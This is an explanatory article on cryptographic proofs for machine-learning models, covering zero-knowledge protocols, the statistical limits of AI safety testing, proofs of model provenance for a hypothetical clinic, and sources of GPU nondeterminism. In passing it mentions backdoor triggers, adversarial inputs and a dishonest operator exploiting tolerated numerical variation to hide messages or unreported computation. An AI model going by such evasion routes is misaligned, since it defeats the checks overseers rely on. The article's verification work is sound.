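# Verifiable computation for AI systems: what cryptographic proofs can and cannot guarantee about machine-learning models

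## What cryptographic proofs promise and what learned models lack

Verifiable computation is a branch of cryptography that lets one party check that another carried out a stated computation correctly, without trusting that party and usually without repeating the work. Its theory dates from the 1980s. Justin Thaler wrote in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2022) that the field had moved from theory to practice within the preceding decade. Researchers have applied its methods to machine learning since about 2017.

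Verifiable computation is of interest for AI because customers send inputs to a company's servers and get outputs back without seeing the model, which the company may treat as a trade secret. Customers often could not afford to run the model themselves anyway. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* that the company might make up the result, take a shortcut, or run a different model from the one it advertises. Cryptography can rule these out. Customers also want to know whether the answer is right and whether the model is safe, but these are harder to prove because for most tasks nobody has written down exactly what a right answer or a safe model is.

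### Proofs about computations

In a proof system, a prover tries to convince a verifier, who checks the proof. For AI models, the prover is usually the company that runs the model, and the verifier is a customer or an auditor. The prover's public claim is called the statement, for example "77 is the product of two primes". The witness is the data that makes the statement true, here 7 and 11. The relation is the exact rule connecting them, which here requires both numbers to be prime and their product to be 77. For a model, Peng and colleagues write the relation as f_θ(x) − ŷ = 0. The input x and the output ŷ are public, and the witness is θ, the model's internal numbers.

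Handing over the witness would prove the statement, but it would also give the secret away. Kolli and Anand (2026), in *Lecture 10*, their notes on a class that the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser taught at MIT, describe a way around this for square roots. The arithmetic is modulo N, which means keeping only the remainder after division by N. If N is the product of two large secret primes, no known method finds square roots modulo N in a feasible time. Alice, the prover, has a number x whose square leaves the remainder y, and wants to convince Bob that y has a square root without revealing x. One round goes like this:

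1. Alice picks a random number r and sends Bob s = r² mod N.
2. Bob tosses a coin and sends the result b, which is 0 or 1.
3. Alice replies with z = r if b is 0, and with z = r·x mod N if b is 1.
4. Bob accepts if z² equals s·y^b mod N.

As a small example, let N = 77 and x = 10, so that y = 23. Alice picks r = 6 and sends 36. If Bob's coin gives 0, she reveals 6 and Bob checks that 6² is 36. If it gives 1, she sends 60 and Bob checks that 60² and 36 × 23 leave the same remainder (58) when divided by 77.

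The protocol is complete, meaning that an honest Alice with a true statement always passes. It is also sound, meaning that a false statement rarely gets through. If y has no square root, Alice can have a good reply to at most one of Bob's two questions, because dividing one good reply by the other would give a square root of y. So she fails at least half the time. Finally, the protocol is zero-knowledge, meaning that Bob learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Bob could have forged the whole exchange perfectly on his own, by choosing b and z first and working backwards to a matching s, so the exchange cannot contain Alice's secret.

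A single round gives a weak guarantee because a cheating prover can pass it half the time. After k independent rounds, the chance of accepting a false statement, called the soundness error, is at most (1/2)^k. With 100 rounds, it is at most 2^-100, or about 8 in 10^31.

For AI, the most important property of this bound is that it holds for every false statement and every strategy a cheating prover might try. The probability is taken only over Bob's own coin tosses, so he needs no assumption about which claims Alice tends to make. *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning*, by Hao, Chen and colleagues, applies the same definition to models. It requires the probability that the verifier accepts an output different from what the model computes on the input to be negligible.

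Many practical systems relax this guarantee by using what Thaler calls an argument, in which convincing "proofs" of false statements exist but take an infeasible amount of computing power to find. Soundness then holds against every efficient cheater, on the explicit assumption that some problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard. In a 2025 lecture at the University of Oxford, Goldwasser argued for assuming a limit on the attacker's computing time but not a particular strategy, because the attacker need not follow it. The guarantee is also one-sided, because a statement the verifier rejects may still be true.

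A model provider also needs commitments and SNARKs. A commitment is a short fingerprint that binds its maker to one set of data without revealing it. A company that publishes a commitment to its model cannot later claim that it committed to a different one. Without a commitment, a proof that *some* model turns this input into this output would be nearly useless, because someone could build a model to produce almost any output. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) replaces the back-and-forth between prover and verifier with one short message. Checking that message takes far less work than running the computation itself, so a phone could check a SNARK for a computation that only a data centre could run. "Of knowledge" means that a successful prover must have the witness, not just be right that one exists.

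These tools are very general. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that every statement with an efficiently checkable witness has a zero-knowledge proof. However, the tools require an exact relation that defines which witnesses are valid for each statement.

### Models found by optimisation

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them. *Lecture 3* (Koplow and Vedula, 2026), a set of notes from the same MIT course, describes the procedure for a simple network. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, applies a simple function to every result (commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and passes the new list on. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. A language model works on tokens, which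 are words or pieces of words. Its forward pass gives a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes.

All of this is ordinary arithmetic, and a prover can in principle prove it like any other computation. The difficulty is that the weights come from training, not from a person choosing each one. Training starts from random weights. Each step draws a small batch of examples, measures the model's error on them with a formula called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training a large model repeats this step an enormous number of times.

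Developers specify a procedure and a loss, and training produces the behaviour. For a program that sorts lists, every possible list has one correct result, and a mathematician can prove that the program always produces it. For a program that recognises cats in photographs, the nearest thing to a definition of "cat" is a set of labelled photographs. Correctness is even harder to define for generated text and images. Koplow and Vedula describe the aim as output that looks as if it came from the same source as the training data, and add that this has no universally correct definition. In the Oxford lecture, Goldwasser complained more broadly that researchers very rarely define what they are doing in machine-learning papers. Her example was alignment, roughly the aim of getting models to do what people want, which she found described in words but never defined.

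Learning theory does offer guarantees about a model's expected loss over a distribution D, which represents all the inputs the model might meet and how often each occurs. Developers cannot observe the expected loss directly, so they measure the average loss on a sample. A typical theorem gives a "probably approximately correct" guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training sample, the expected loss is at most ε. Even where such a theorem applies, it bounds only an average. A classifier that errs on 1% of inputs from D may err on any particular input, and the theorem does not identify which inputs it gets wrong. In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) ask whether anyone can verify that an individual patient's diagnosis is correct when it comes from a model with 99% accuracy on a medical benchmark.

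### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester tries n inputs drawn independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once n reaches about 3/p. So if n tests show no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, which is best known from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise see a run of complication-free operations as a sign that a technique is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. The middle column below gives Kaur's figures down to one in 100,000; the other entries follow from the same formula.

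| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed, 5% chance of error | Clean tests needed, 2^-100 chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 69,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 693,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 6.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 69 million |

The soundness error of a proof, here 2^-100, corresponds to the 5% chance that the tester accepts a false claim about the failure rate, not to the failure rate of one in a million. Reducing that chance from 5% to 2^-100 takes only about 23 times as many tests. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests, and no finite number of random tests can show that it is zero. A proof system has no such rate, because its soundness guarantee covers every input rather than all but a small share of them.

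Testing works well for common failures, as Kaur insists against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, and the first row of the table supports this. It is much less reliable for rare failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a perfect score on it bounds the failure rate at 0.57%. A model that fails once in a thousand requests would still get a perfect score 59% of the time. Even a failure rate of one in a million may still be too high, because a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail a thousand times daily.

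The harm a given rate allows also depends on what happens between attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, where an AI agent has failed ten out of ten tests at each step. They ask how many attempts the agent could make before the risk of it completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

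The formula assumes independent tests, but the prompts in real test sets are rarely independent. Many are often written from a few templates, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others. By Kaur's approximation, with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. A model that passes a prompt once may also fail it on another run, because language models usually pick their tokens partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports 100 runs for each combination of model, prompt and randomness setting. Every model tested sometimes failed on repeated prompts, and a single run per prompt can easily miss such failures.

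A larger limitation is that the bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) is careful about this. Its system, which has language models turn written descriptions into a formal engineering notation, ended with valid output in all 604 test cases. The paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5% for cases from the tested mixture, and makes no such claim for arbitrary inputs. Kaur gives the general reason. All the failures could sit in a region that the test distribution almost never reaches and real use reaches constantly, so without some assumption linking the two, a clean record puts no upper limit on failures in use. The gap is not hypothetical either. When Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, prompts within the test sets were more than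 three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. (Ordinary queries are only part of the story; the prompts might resemble real attacks more closely, and Kaur had no large public collection of attacks to compare.)

The problem is worse with an attacker, who chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random. The attacker may search for an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, or may know the secret trigger for a backdoor planted during training. They can then use such an input every time, even if random testing would hit it only once in a trillion tries.

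A cryptographic proof's worst-case guarantee applies only to the statement being proved. Peng and colleagues sort the field into proofs of training, testing and inference, which certify respectively that the weights came from the declared training procedure, that a reported score came from the declared test, and that an output came from the declared model. Each of these statements describes a computation, and proving that a computation was done as stated does not prove that its result is good. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan warn that a model produced by running the stated training procedure on the stated data need not be accurate, robust, fair or aligned. The patient with the medical file could receive a proof, with a soundness error of 2^-100, that the diagnosis is exactly what the hospital's chosen model computes from that file. The proof would be valid even if the diagnosis were wrong.

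## Writing down exactly what is to be proved

Suppose a clinic pays a company to use its hosted language model, which reads patients' records and drafts advice about their medication. In spring, an auditor tested the model on 3,000 records and found no dangerous advice. This gives 95% confidence that the model would give dangerous advice on fewer than about one in 1,000 such records. It is now June, and the clinic wants evidence about the new replies it gets every day, but the company keeps the model's weights secret.

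The company may have moved to a cheaper model since spring, or another party could be at fault. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026), which introduces a proof system called FlashProve, mentions routing services that swap models to save money and attackers who tamper with the text. The auditor cannot check this any more than the clinic can. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of researchers in May, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods. With such a proof, customers could tell whether they are getting the model that third parties evaluated or a modified one for which the results no longer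 hold.

Before asking for a proof, the clinic has to choose a claim and write it as an exact relation, because phrases like "the same model as in spring" and "good advice" are not yet formulas.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

In the table below, C is the company's commitment, W the weights, x an input and y an output. A is the architecture, the fixed procedure for using the weights. Every relation that contains W also requires W to open C, meaning that C is the fingerprint of W.

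| Claim | Relation | Public | Secret | What the formula leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This reply came from the committed weights | A(W, x) = y | A, C, x, y | W | Whether C is the model the clinic has in mind |
| Those weights scored s on data set D | the average of g(A(W, xᵢ), aᵢ) over D is s | A, C, g, s, and D or its fingerprint | W, sometimes D | Whether D resembles the clinic's patients |
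| They have property P on every input in region R | P(x, A(W, x)) holds for all x in R | A, C, P, R | W | Properties with no exact definition, such as "never gives dangerous advice" |
| Procedure T produced them from data D | T(D, r) = W | T, C, the fingerprint of D | W, D, the random choices r | Whether D is accurate and suitable |
| This reply is correct or harmless | Correct(x, y) | x, y | nothing | For most tasks, Correct itself |

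The claims become more ambitious down the table, but a proof of one does not supply the others.

For the score, g is a grading rule that compares the model's output with a reference answer aᵢ. On a multiple-choice test, g is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Free text is harder to grade. If doctors judged the 3,000 replies in the spring audit, a proof could take their verdicts as data and cover only the counting. If another model did the grading, the proof could also cover the grader's computation, but the score would be no more reliable than the grader. A company that sees D before it commits to its weights can train the model on the answers. In an early scheme, *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), the provider commits to the weights and the customer picks a random sample, large enough to estimate the accuracy within a chosen error and confidence level.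 *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs of training, includes a relation of the same form for language models, in which the committed weights reach a stated objective value on a public set of texts. That relation covers how well the weights fit the texts, but not how the trainer found them.

A property has to hold for every input in a region, and the region is usually far too large to test one input at a time. If each pixel in a small 784-pixel image can keep its brightness or move one step up or down, there are 3^784, or about 10^374, possible images. The company therefore needs a mathematical argument that covers the whole region, and the cryptographic proof shows that this argument is valid for the hidden weights. "None of these changes alters the predicted class" is an exact property, but "the model never recommends a dangerous dose" becomes one only after someone specifies which doses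 are dangerous for each patient and how to extract the dose from free text.

The training relation treats the training procedure as a function of the data and of random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. It suggests that such a protocol could reveal whether a developer had used specific harmful or beneficial sources. A match against a list of known documents is easy to write as a formula, unlike a property such as "contains no bad medical advice". *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) surveys the field and finds that most work concerns inference, with little on data preparation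 or training.

The clinic cares most about correctness, and the relation for correctness does not contain the model's weights. If someone could write Correct(x, y) as a program, the clinic could run it on each reply without needing to know which model wrote the reply. Such a program is a few lines long for a sum or a sorted list. For medication advice, the clinic could write part of one, such as a check that no dose exceeds the maximum in a published table. That check would miss a drug that is safe for most people but dangerous for this patient. Harmlessness is even harder to write as a program, because it also depends on what the reader does with the reply.

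The most practical starting point is therefore provenance, a proof that each June reply came from the model the auditor tested. This lets the clinic rely on the spring results, within the limits of those tests, though it doesn't guarantee the quality of any single reply.

### The inference relation

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement for a hidden language model. The provider publishes the architecture A and a commitment C, and returns each output y together with a proof. The relation, written in full, is:

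*There exist weights W and a random value r such that Com(W, r) = C and A(W, x) = y.*

Com is the public procedure for making commitments, and r is the random value that stops anyone from testing guesses about W against C. The statement is (A, C, x, y), and the witness consists of W, r and any intermediate values the proof system needs.

Taken literally, the words "there exist" make the relation true of nearly every reply. A model with ten billion 8-bit weights has 2^(80 billion) possible settings, but a 256-bit fingerprint has only 2^256 possible values. Many settings therefore share each fingerprint, and some of them will almost certainly turn x into any given y. The proof is still meaningful because the prover must possess W, and nobody can feasibly find a second set of weights with the same fingerprint. The company therefore has only one set of weights with that fingerprint, and those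 weights produce y. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which proposes a system for commercial services, reports the same problem with fingerprints of a model's intermediate results. An earlier design used fingerprints with so many possible originals that the claim "a consistent computation exists" was trivially true.

In this relation, "public" means known to the verifier, not published. The clinic's input contains a patient's record, and the clinic can check the proof without showing that record to anyone new. An outside auditor who checks proofs on the clinic's behalf may not be entitled to see the record. *NanoZK* (2026) lets the prompt be part of the witness, so the auditor sees only a fingerprint of it. The company still sees the record unencrypted, because it has to run the model on it.

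The input x in the relation may also differ from the text the clinic typed. Software first splits the text into tokens and converts them into lists of numbers. The relation proved in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) starts with this encoded input and leaves out the original tokens. A customer of such a system has to check the encoding separately, because otherwise the proof could be about a different question.

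### Which model the commitment stands for

Gong and colleagues call the guarantee "commitment-relative" because it ties each output to the weights the company committed to, not to any outside reference. A company could commit in June to a model that is cheaper to run, give it the same name as its spring model, and still produce a valid proof for every reply.

The clinic therefore needs a link between C and the audit. If the weights are public, anyone can compute C from them. In *Sable*, a proof system for such models, Solberg (2026) has a registry publish the commitment when the model is released, and the verifier must never get it from the server. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, which also deals with public models, has the publisher submit the architecture and weights to a trusted registrar before any customer sends a request.

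An auditor doesn't need access to secret weights if the company proves that those weights produced the test replies. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), the company proves its model's output on every item of a test set and combines the proofs into a certificate that contains the score and a fingerprint of the weights. Later it can prove that a new reply came from weights with the same fingerprint. In the clinic's case, the auditor would collect 3,000 proofs in spring and print C in the audit report, and the clinic would check the proof for each June reply against that C. If the auditor used the service as an ordinary customer, without collecting proofs, nothing would connect its results to C, even if the company published C on the same day.

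An auditor may also have tested a different function from the one in the proof, because the two can use different number formats. Models normally compute with decimal numbers, but most proof systems need whole numbers, so the provider's proof covers an integer version of the model. Solberg notes that the statement being proved does not involve the original decimal version.

Companies also change their services for legitimate reasons. *CertClaim* (2026), which deals with coding assistants, lists what a provider controls, including the weights, the sampling settings, the reasoning mode, the system prompts and added context, and the numerical format. It uses no cryptographic proof and judges a service only by what customers receive. It argues that existing tests of this kind either accuse honest providers who made authorised changes or miss models derived from the claimed one. It proposes making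 the list of authorised deployments part of the claim. The clinic could do the same by replacing the single commitment with a list C₁, …, Cₖ and requiring each reply to come from one of the listed versions. The auditor would then have to test every version or explain why the results for one apply to another.

### Prompts, tools and the end of the reply

A company that hosts a model usually puts its own instructions, the system prompt, before the customer's words, and it may add search results or the output of other software. Changing the system prompt can change the model's advice even when the weights stay the same. A clinic that knows only its own part of the input cannot check a relation in which x is the whole input.

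Solberg requires the customer to receive the full sequence of tokens, including any system prompt, and the verifier rejects a proof about a sequence whose beginning is hidden. Companies that treat their prompts as trade secrets would not accept that. Song instead includes the hidden prompts in the commitment, together with the weights, the number formats, the templates that assemble the input, the sampling rule and the stopping rule. If the company changes its system prompt in May, the published fingerprint changes as well. The clinic can then tell that the auditor tested a different configuration, without learning the new prompt.

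The bare relation also describes one forward pass, and a reply takes many. Combining Solberg's and Song's definitions gives a fuller relation for a complete reply. It requires that:

1. the weights W and the hidden prompt h open the commitment C;
2. the committed template combines h with the clinic's request x into one sequence of tokens;
3. each token of y follows from that sequence and the earlier tokens of y under the committed sampling rule, with randomness the company cannot choose freely;
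4. y ends at a stop token or at the agreed maximum length, and nowhere earlier.

Without the last condition, the beginning of any valid reply would also count as valid. The company, or an attacker, could cut "This dose is safe unless the patient takes warfarin" down to "This dose is safe", and the proof would still pass.

Systems that prove inference can differ considerably on these points. Solberg's proof covers every token of a reply, the sampling and the stopping rule. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check sampling and cannot distinguish a reply that was cut short from one that ended there. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next token after a given text. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser test. However, FlashProve keeps the weights secret, while each of Solberg's proofs leaks a little information about them.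 About 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights, so a company with a secret model could not use Solberg's system in its current form.

A relation may also tolerate deviations. Song wants companies to keep their ordinary software, which rounds decimal numbers slightly differently from run to run, and to prove only randomly chosen pieces of each computation. The relation therefore allows some of the computation to be wrong and some of the tokens to break the sampling rule. Both limits are 50% by default. A company could skip just under half of the committed computation in each part of the process, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Song defends the default by arguing that realistic cheating affects much of the computation. For example, sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly all of it wrong. Lowering the limits to 10% raises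 the number of pieces to prove from 315 to 2,073. The default seems too loose for the clinic, since an attacker can reverse medical advice by changing one word.

Another loophole would let a company save money by answering a new request with a stored reply and its old proof, which is still valid. Song has the customer add a fresh random number, called a nonce, to each request, so that an old proof won't match a new request.

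### Where the input came from

Even if the company handles the input correctly, the input itself may be false. If a nurse enters a child's weight as 80 kg instead of 8 kg, the model may suggest ten times the right dose, and the proof will still be valid.

The income check that Scaramuzza and colleagues use to explain zero-knowledge proofs has the same gap. A citizen proves that their income is below $30,000 without revealing it. The threshold is public and the income is the witness. As written, the relation requires only that the citizen know some number below 30,000, not that the number be their income.

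*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computational integrity, meaning that the output really is the program's output on the input, from data integrity, meaning that the program fetched its data from the right place. For example, when a program looks up the weather in New York on a particular website, software called an oracle can guarantee that the report came from that site, but not that it is raining in New York. Allen and colleagues add that a trustworthy source is often a good proxy for trustworthy data. The same limit applies when a model consults a drug database while writing a reply, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of external tools' results from what the system guarantees.

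Digital signatures can close part of the gap. A laboratory analyser could hold a secret key and sign each result m, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. The relation would then also require that the signature on m is valid for that device and that x follows from m by a stated rule, such as "copy the potassium level and the date". The complete result can stay in the witness, so an auditor could confirm where the number came from without seeing the rest of the patient's file. This would rule out the nurse's typing error for that value. But a valid signature shows only that the device's key signed the result. The blood might have come from another patient, the analyser might need calibration, or someone might have extracted the key. Similarly, a camera that signs its photographs might have been pointed at a screen.

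### Correctness and effort

A proof of inference also does not show that the company did the work it charges for, though many people expect it to. The relation requires only that y be the right output for the committed weights, so a company that finds a quicker way to compute y also satisfies it. Gong and colleagues showed in 2026 that valid proofs do not establish that a model is as large as its provider declares. They stress that the proofs are still sound, because they establish exactly what the relation requires. People misread the proofs, and Gong and colleagues found this mistake in popular explanations, including a glossary by the hardware-wallet maker Ledger that treats a certificate as confirmation of the model's size.

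This matters less for the clinic than it does where a price or a rule depends on the model's size. If the auditor tested the model behind C and the June replies come from the same C, the replies have the behaviour the auditor measured, whatever the model's real size. But a customer who pays by the parameter could be overcharged, and a regulator who sets limits by computing power could not rely on the declared architecture. Song also notes that the proof shows that the company has a suitable record of the computation, but not which machine carried it out or when.

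### What the clinic's statement must name

The clinic can now write its request to the company. Its statement, and the agreement around it, should fix the following:

1. The commitment, or the list of permitted commitments, copied from the auditor's report and not supplied by the company with its replies.
2. The architecture and number format that the auditor tested, and the method for turning text into tokens.
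3. The whole input: the clinic's request, earlier turns of the conversation, and the hidden prompts and templates, at least by fingerprint.
4. The sources of any outside data, with the public keys of devices or databases that sign their results.
5. The sampling rule and the origin of its randomness.
6. The complete reply and the rule for ending it.
7. A fresh nonce for each request.
8. The share of the computation or of the tokens that may deviate, which is zero for an exact proof.
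9. The accepted soundness error and the version of the verifier program. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, its formal model and its running code all state the same thing.
10. The replies that need a proof, and what happens when none arrives. As Solberg points out, a server can always decline to answer, so the clinic should count refusals and should not act on a reply whose proof is missing.

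## Making the model's arithmetic exact and repeatable

The relation A(W, x) = y assumes that the weights and the input determine a single output. A proof system needs this because it proves equations, which either hold or fail. An auditor who reruns the model to compare outputs also needs it. If two honest runs can disagree, a mismatch is not evidence of cheating, and a company that does cheat can blame rounding.

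Ordinary language-model services don't meet this condition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The test used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token, so the replies should have been identical. Instead, the model produced 80 different replies. They all matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

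### Why the order of additions matters

Models usually compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. A common format is bfloat16. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give its layout: one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. With a leading 1 that the format leaves out, this makes eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. An odd result lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule rounds it to the one whose last binary digit is 0. Adding 1 twice to 256 can therefore give two answers:

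- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256. The first sum, 257, rounds to 256, and so does the second.
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. The sum in brackets is exactly 2, and bfloat16 can represent 258.

GPUs, the chips that run most large models, usually store running totals in a 32-bit format. This makes the errors much smaller, but the total still depends on the order of addition. Even in Python's 64-bit arithmetic, Thinking Machines Lab got 102 different totals by adding the same eight numbers in random orders.

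Each number in a layer's output is a sum of many products, often thousands. A GPU splits the sum into pieces, computes them in parallel and combines the results. The best split depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model's replies vary mainly because the batch size changes with the load on the server, so the clinic's reply can change when other customers are using the service. Parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order are a common explanation, but they are rarely the cause, because the same batch normally gives the same bits every time.

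The serving software also switches between kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, as the batch grows. In tests reported in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), changing only the load on SGLang, a widely used serving program, changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The number of GPUs that share a model also affects the output, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025). The type of GPU affects it too, because tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices in NVIDIA's chips, differ between generations. Badash and colleagues found that tensor cores of the Ampere generation add eight products to the running total and then eight more, while those of the later Hopper generation add all sixteen in one step and keep one more bit.

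Most of these differences never reach the text. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, worked out when they do. They measured the margin between the two most probable tokens in nats, a logarithmic unit. A margin of 0.1 nats means that the first token is about 10% more probable than the second. In bfloat16, changing the GPU type moved the margin by a median of 0.063 nats, and about 1% of positions have margins below 0.1. For small x, the share of positions with a margin below x is about ρx, where ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17. A shift of size Δ flips the token only if it is larger than the margin and points the right way, so the chance of a flip is roughly

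p ≈ ½ρΔ per token, and 1 − (1 − p)^L over a reply of L tokens.

With ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.063, p is about 0.3%, and a reply of 500 tokens has a 79% chance of at least one flip. In the experiments, with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each benchmark got different replies on different GPUs. One flip usually changes the rest of the reply, because the model then continues from a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from a busy server with replies computed one at a time, and often found hundreds of matching tokens before the first difference and almost none after it.

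LayerCast, proposed in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), reduces variation by computing in 32 bits. Cooper and colleagues found that it cut the median shift to between 0.00002 and 0.00004 nats and the share of differing replies to at most about 0.5%. By their formula, ten times more precision gives a tenth as many flips, and only exact arithmetic gives none. Statistical checks can allow for the noise, but Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that a dishonest operator could use whatever variation a check tolerates to hide messages or unreported computation.

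### Fixing the order, or reproducing it

Thinking Machines Lab adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, using kernels it calls batch-invariant. For matrix multiplication, it split the work the same way for every batch. Attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, needs more care because the sums grow with the text. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 one time and a different number of pieces the next. The batch-invariant version always uses pieces of 256, with a final piece of 232 in this case. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

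LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted the idea, and vLLM, another popular serving program, has a similar mode. Gond and colleagues measured a 24% to 36% drop in throughput in SGLang's mode. Later work has reduced the slowdown considerably. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout training and inference with "minimal performance overhead". *CoRun* (2026) keeps ordinary kernels and pads batches to controlled sizes, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change with the batch because of the software that chooses between kernels. Their system, Detent, finds the few values through which the batch can affect this choice and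 fixes them in advance.

A configuration labelled "deterministic" may still give different results for the same input. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four such configurations of vLLM and SGLang, varying the batch, the way the software splits long prompts, and its reuse of stored intermediate results. Three passed every test with Llama3.1-8B, but none did with Gemma3-4B. Their own engine, designed together with a machine-checked proof of determinism, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They add that a deterministic engine can still compute something other than the intended model, as long as it does so every time.

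Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, uses fast kernels first and corrects the result afterwards:

1. The server writes a few dozen tokens with its ordinary kernels.
2. It recomputes those positions in a pass of fixed size, where the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that point and discards the rest.
4. It replaces its stored intermediate results with the recomputed ones and carries on.

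In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the server had to recompute at most 11% of the tokens. The main advantage of LLM-42 is that it slows only the requests that need determinism. By contrast, when one request in eleven needed it, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all eleven, from a total of 931 tokens per second to 415. A company could use LLM-42 for the clinic's requests only.

None of these systems gives identical results across different generations of GPU. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse does so for the linear layers, which multiply inputs by the model's weights and account for most of the arithmetic. It avoids tensor cores and uses the GPU's general-purpose cores, which follow a public standard for rounding. The order of additions depends only on the dimensions of the matrices. In seven test cases, A100, L40S and H100 GPUs gave identical bits. In full runs of three models on four benchmarks,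 one model's result on one problem still differed, because of an attention kernel that ReproFuse doesn't control. Cooper and colleagues also traced some differences to Llama-3.2's standard template, which puts the current date into the system prompt, so runs on different days had different inputs.

A verifier can also simulate the GPU's arithmetic without changing the company's kernels. Badash and colleagues worked out the tensor cores' undocumented rounding rules by testing them with chosen numbers. To find how many bits the hardware keeps, for example, they added 1, −1 and a tiny number, shrinking the tiny number until it vanished from the result. Their simulator, Hawkeye, runs on an ordinary processor and matched the GPU in all of 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. However, it takes 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. An 8-billion-parameter model does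 about that much arithmetic for every nine tokens, so checking a 500-token reply would take roughly 45 minutes. So far, Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication, not attention.

Cankaya reproduced more of the model in June 2026. Repeated runs with unmodified software gave bit-for-bit identical results when five things stayed the same: the GPU model, the weights in their deployed format, the division of work between GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each forward pass. If a company records these, a verifier can repeat the computation exactly. Cankaya's emulator, which needs no GPU, matched every intermediate value in a full pass through the small model Qwen3-4B on short texts. It failed in one setting, where an H100 used a proprietary kernel for 100-token texts.

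The rule that identical conditions give identical bits has exceptions. Cankaya traced one to certain compressed models, whose kernels add numbers in whatever order they arrive. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports another on NVIDIA's GH200, where repeated runs matched at only 30% of positions until the researchers turned off one attention library. The records also need protection against lying, because a company that can report any batch size can try several and pick the reply it prefers.

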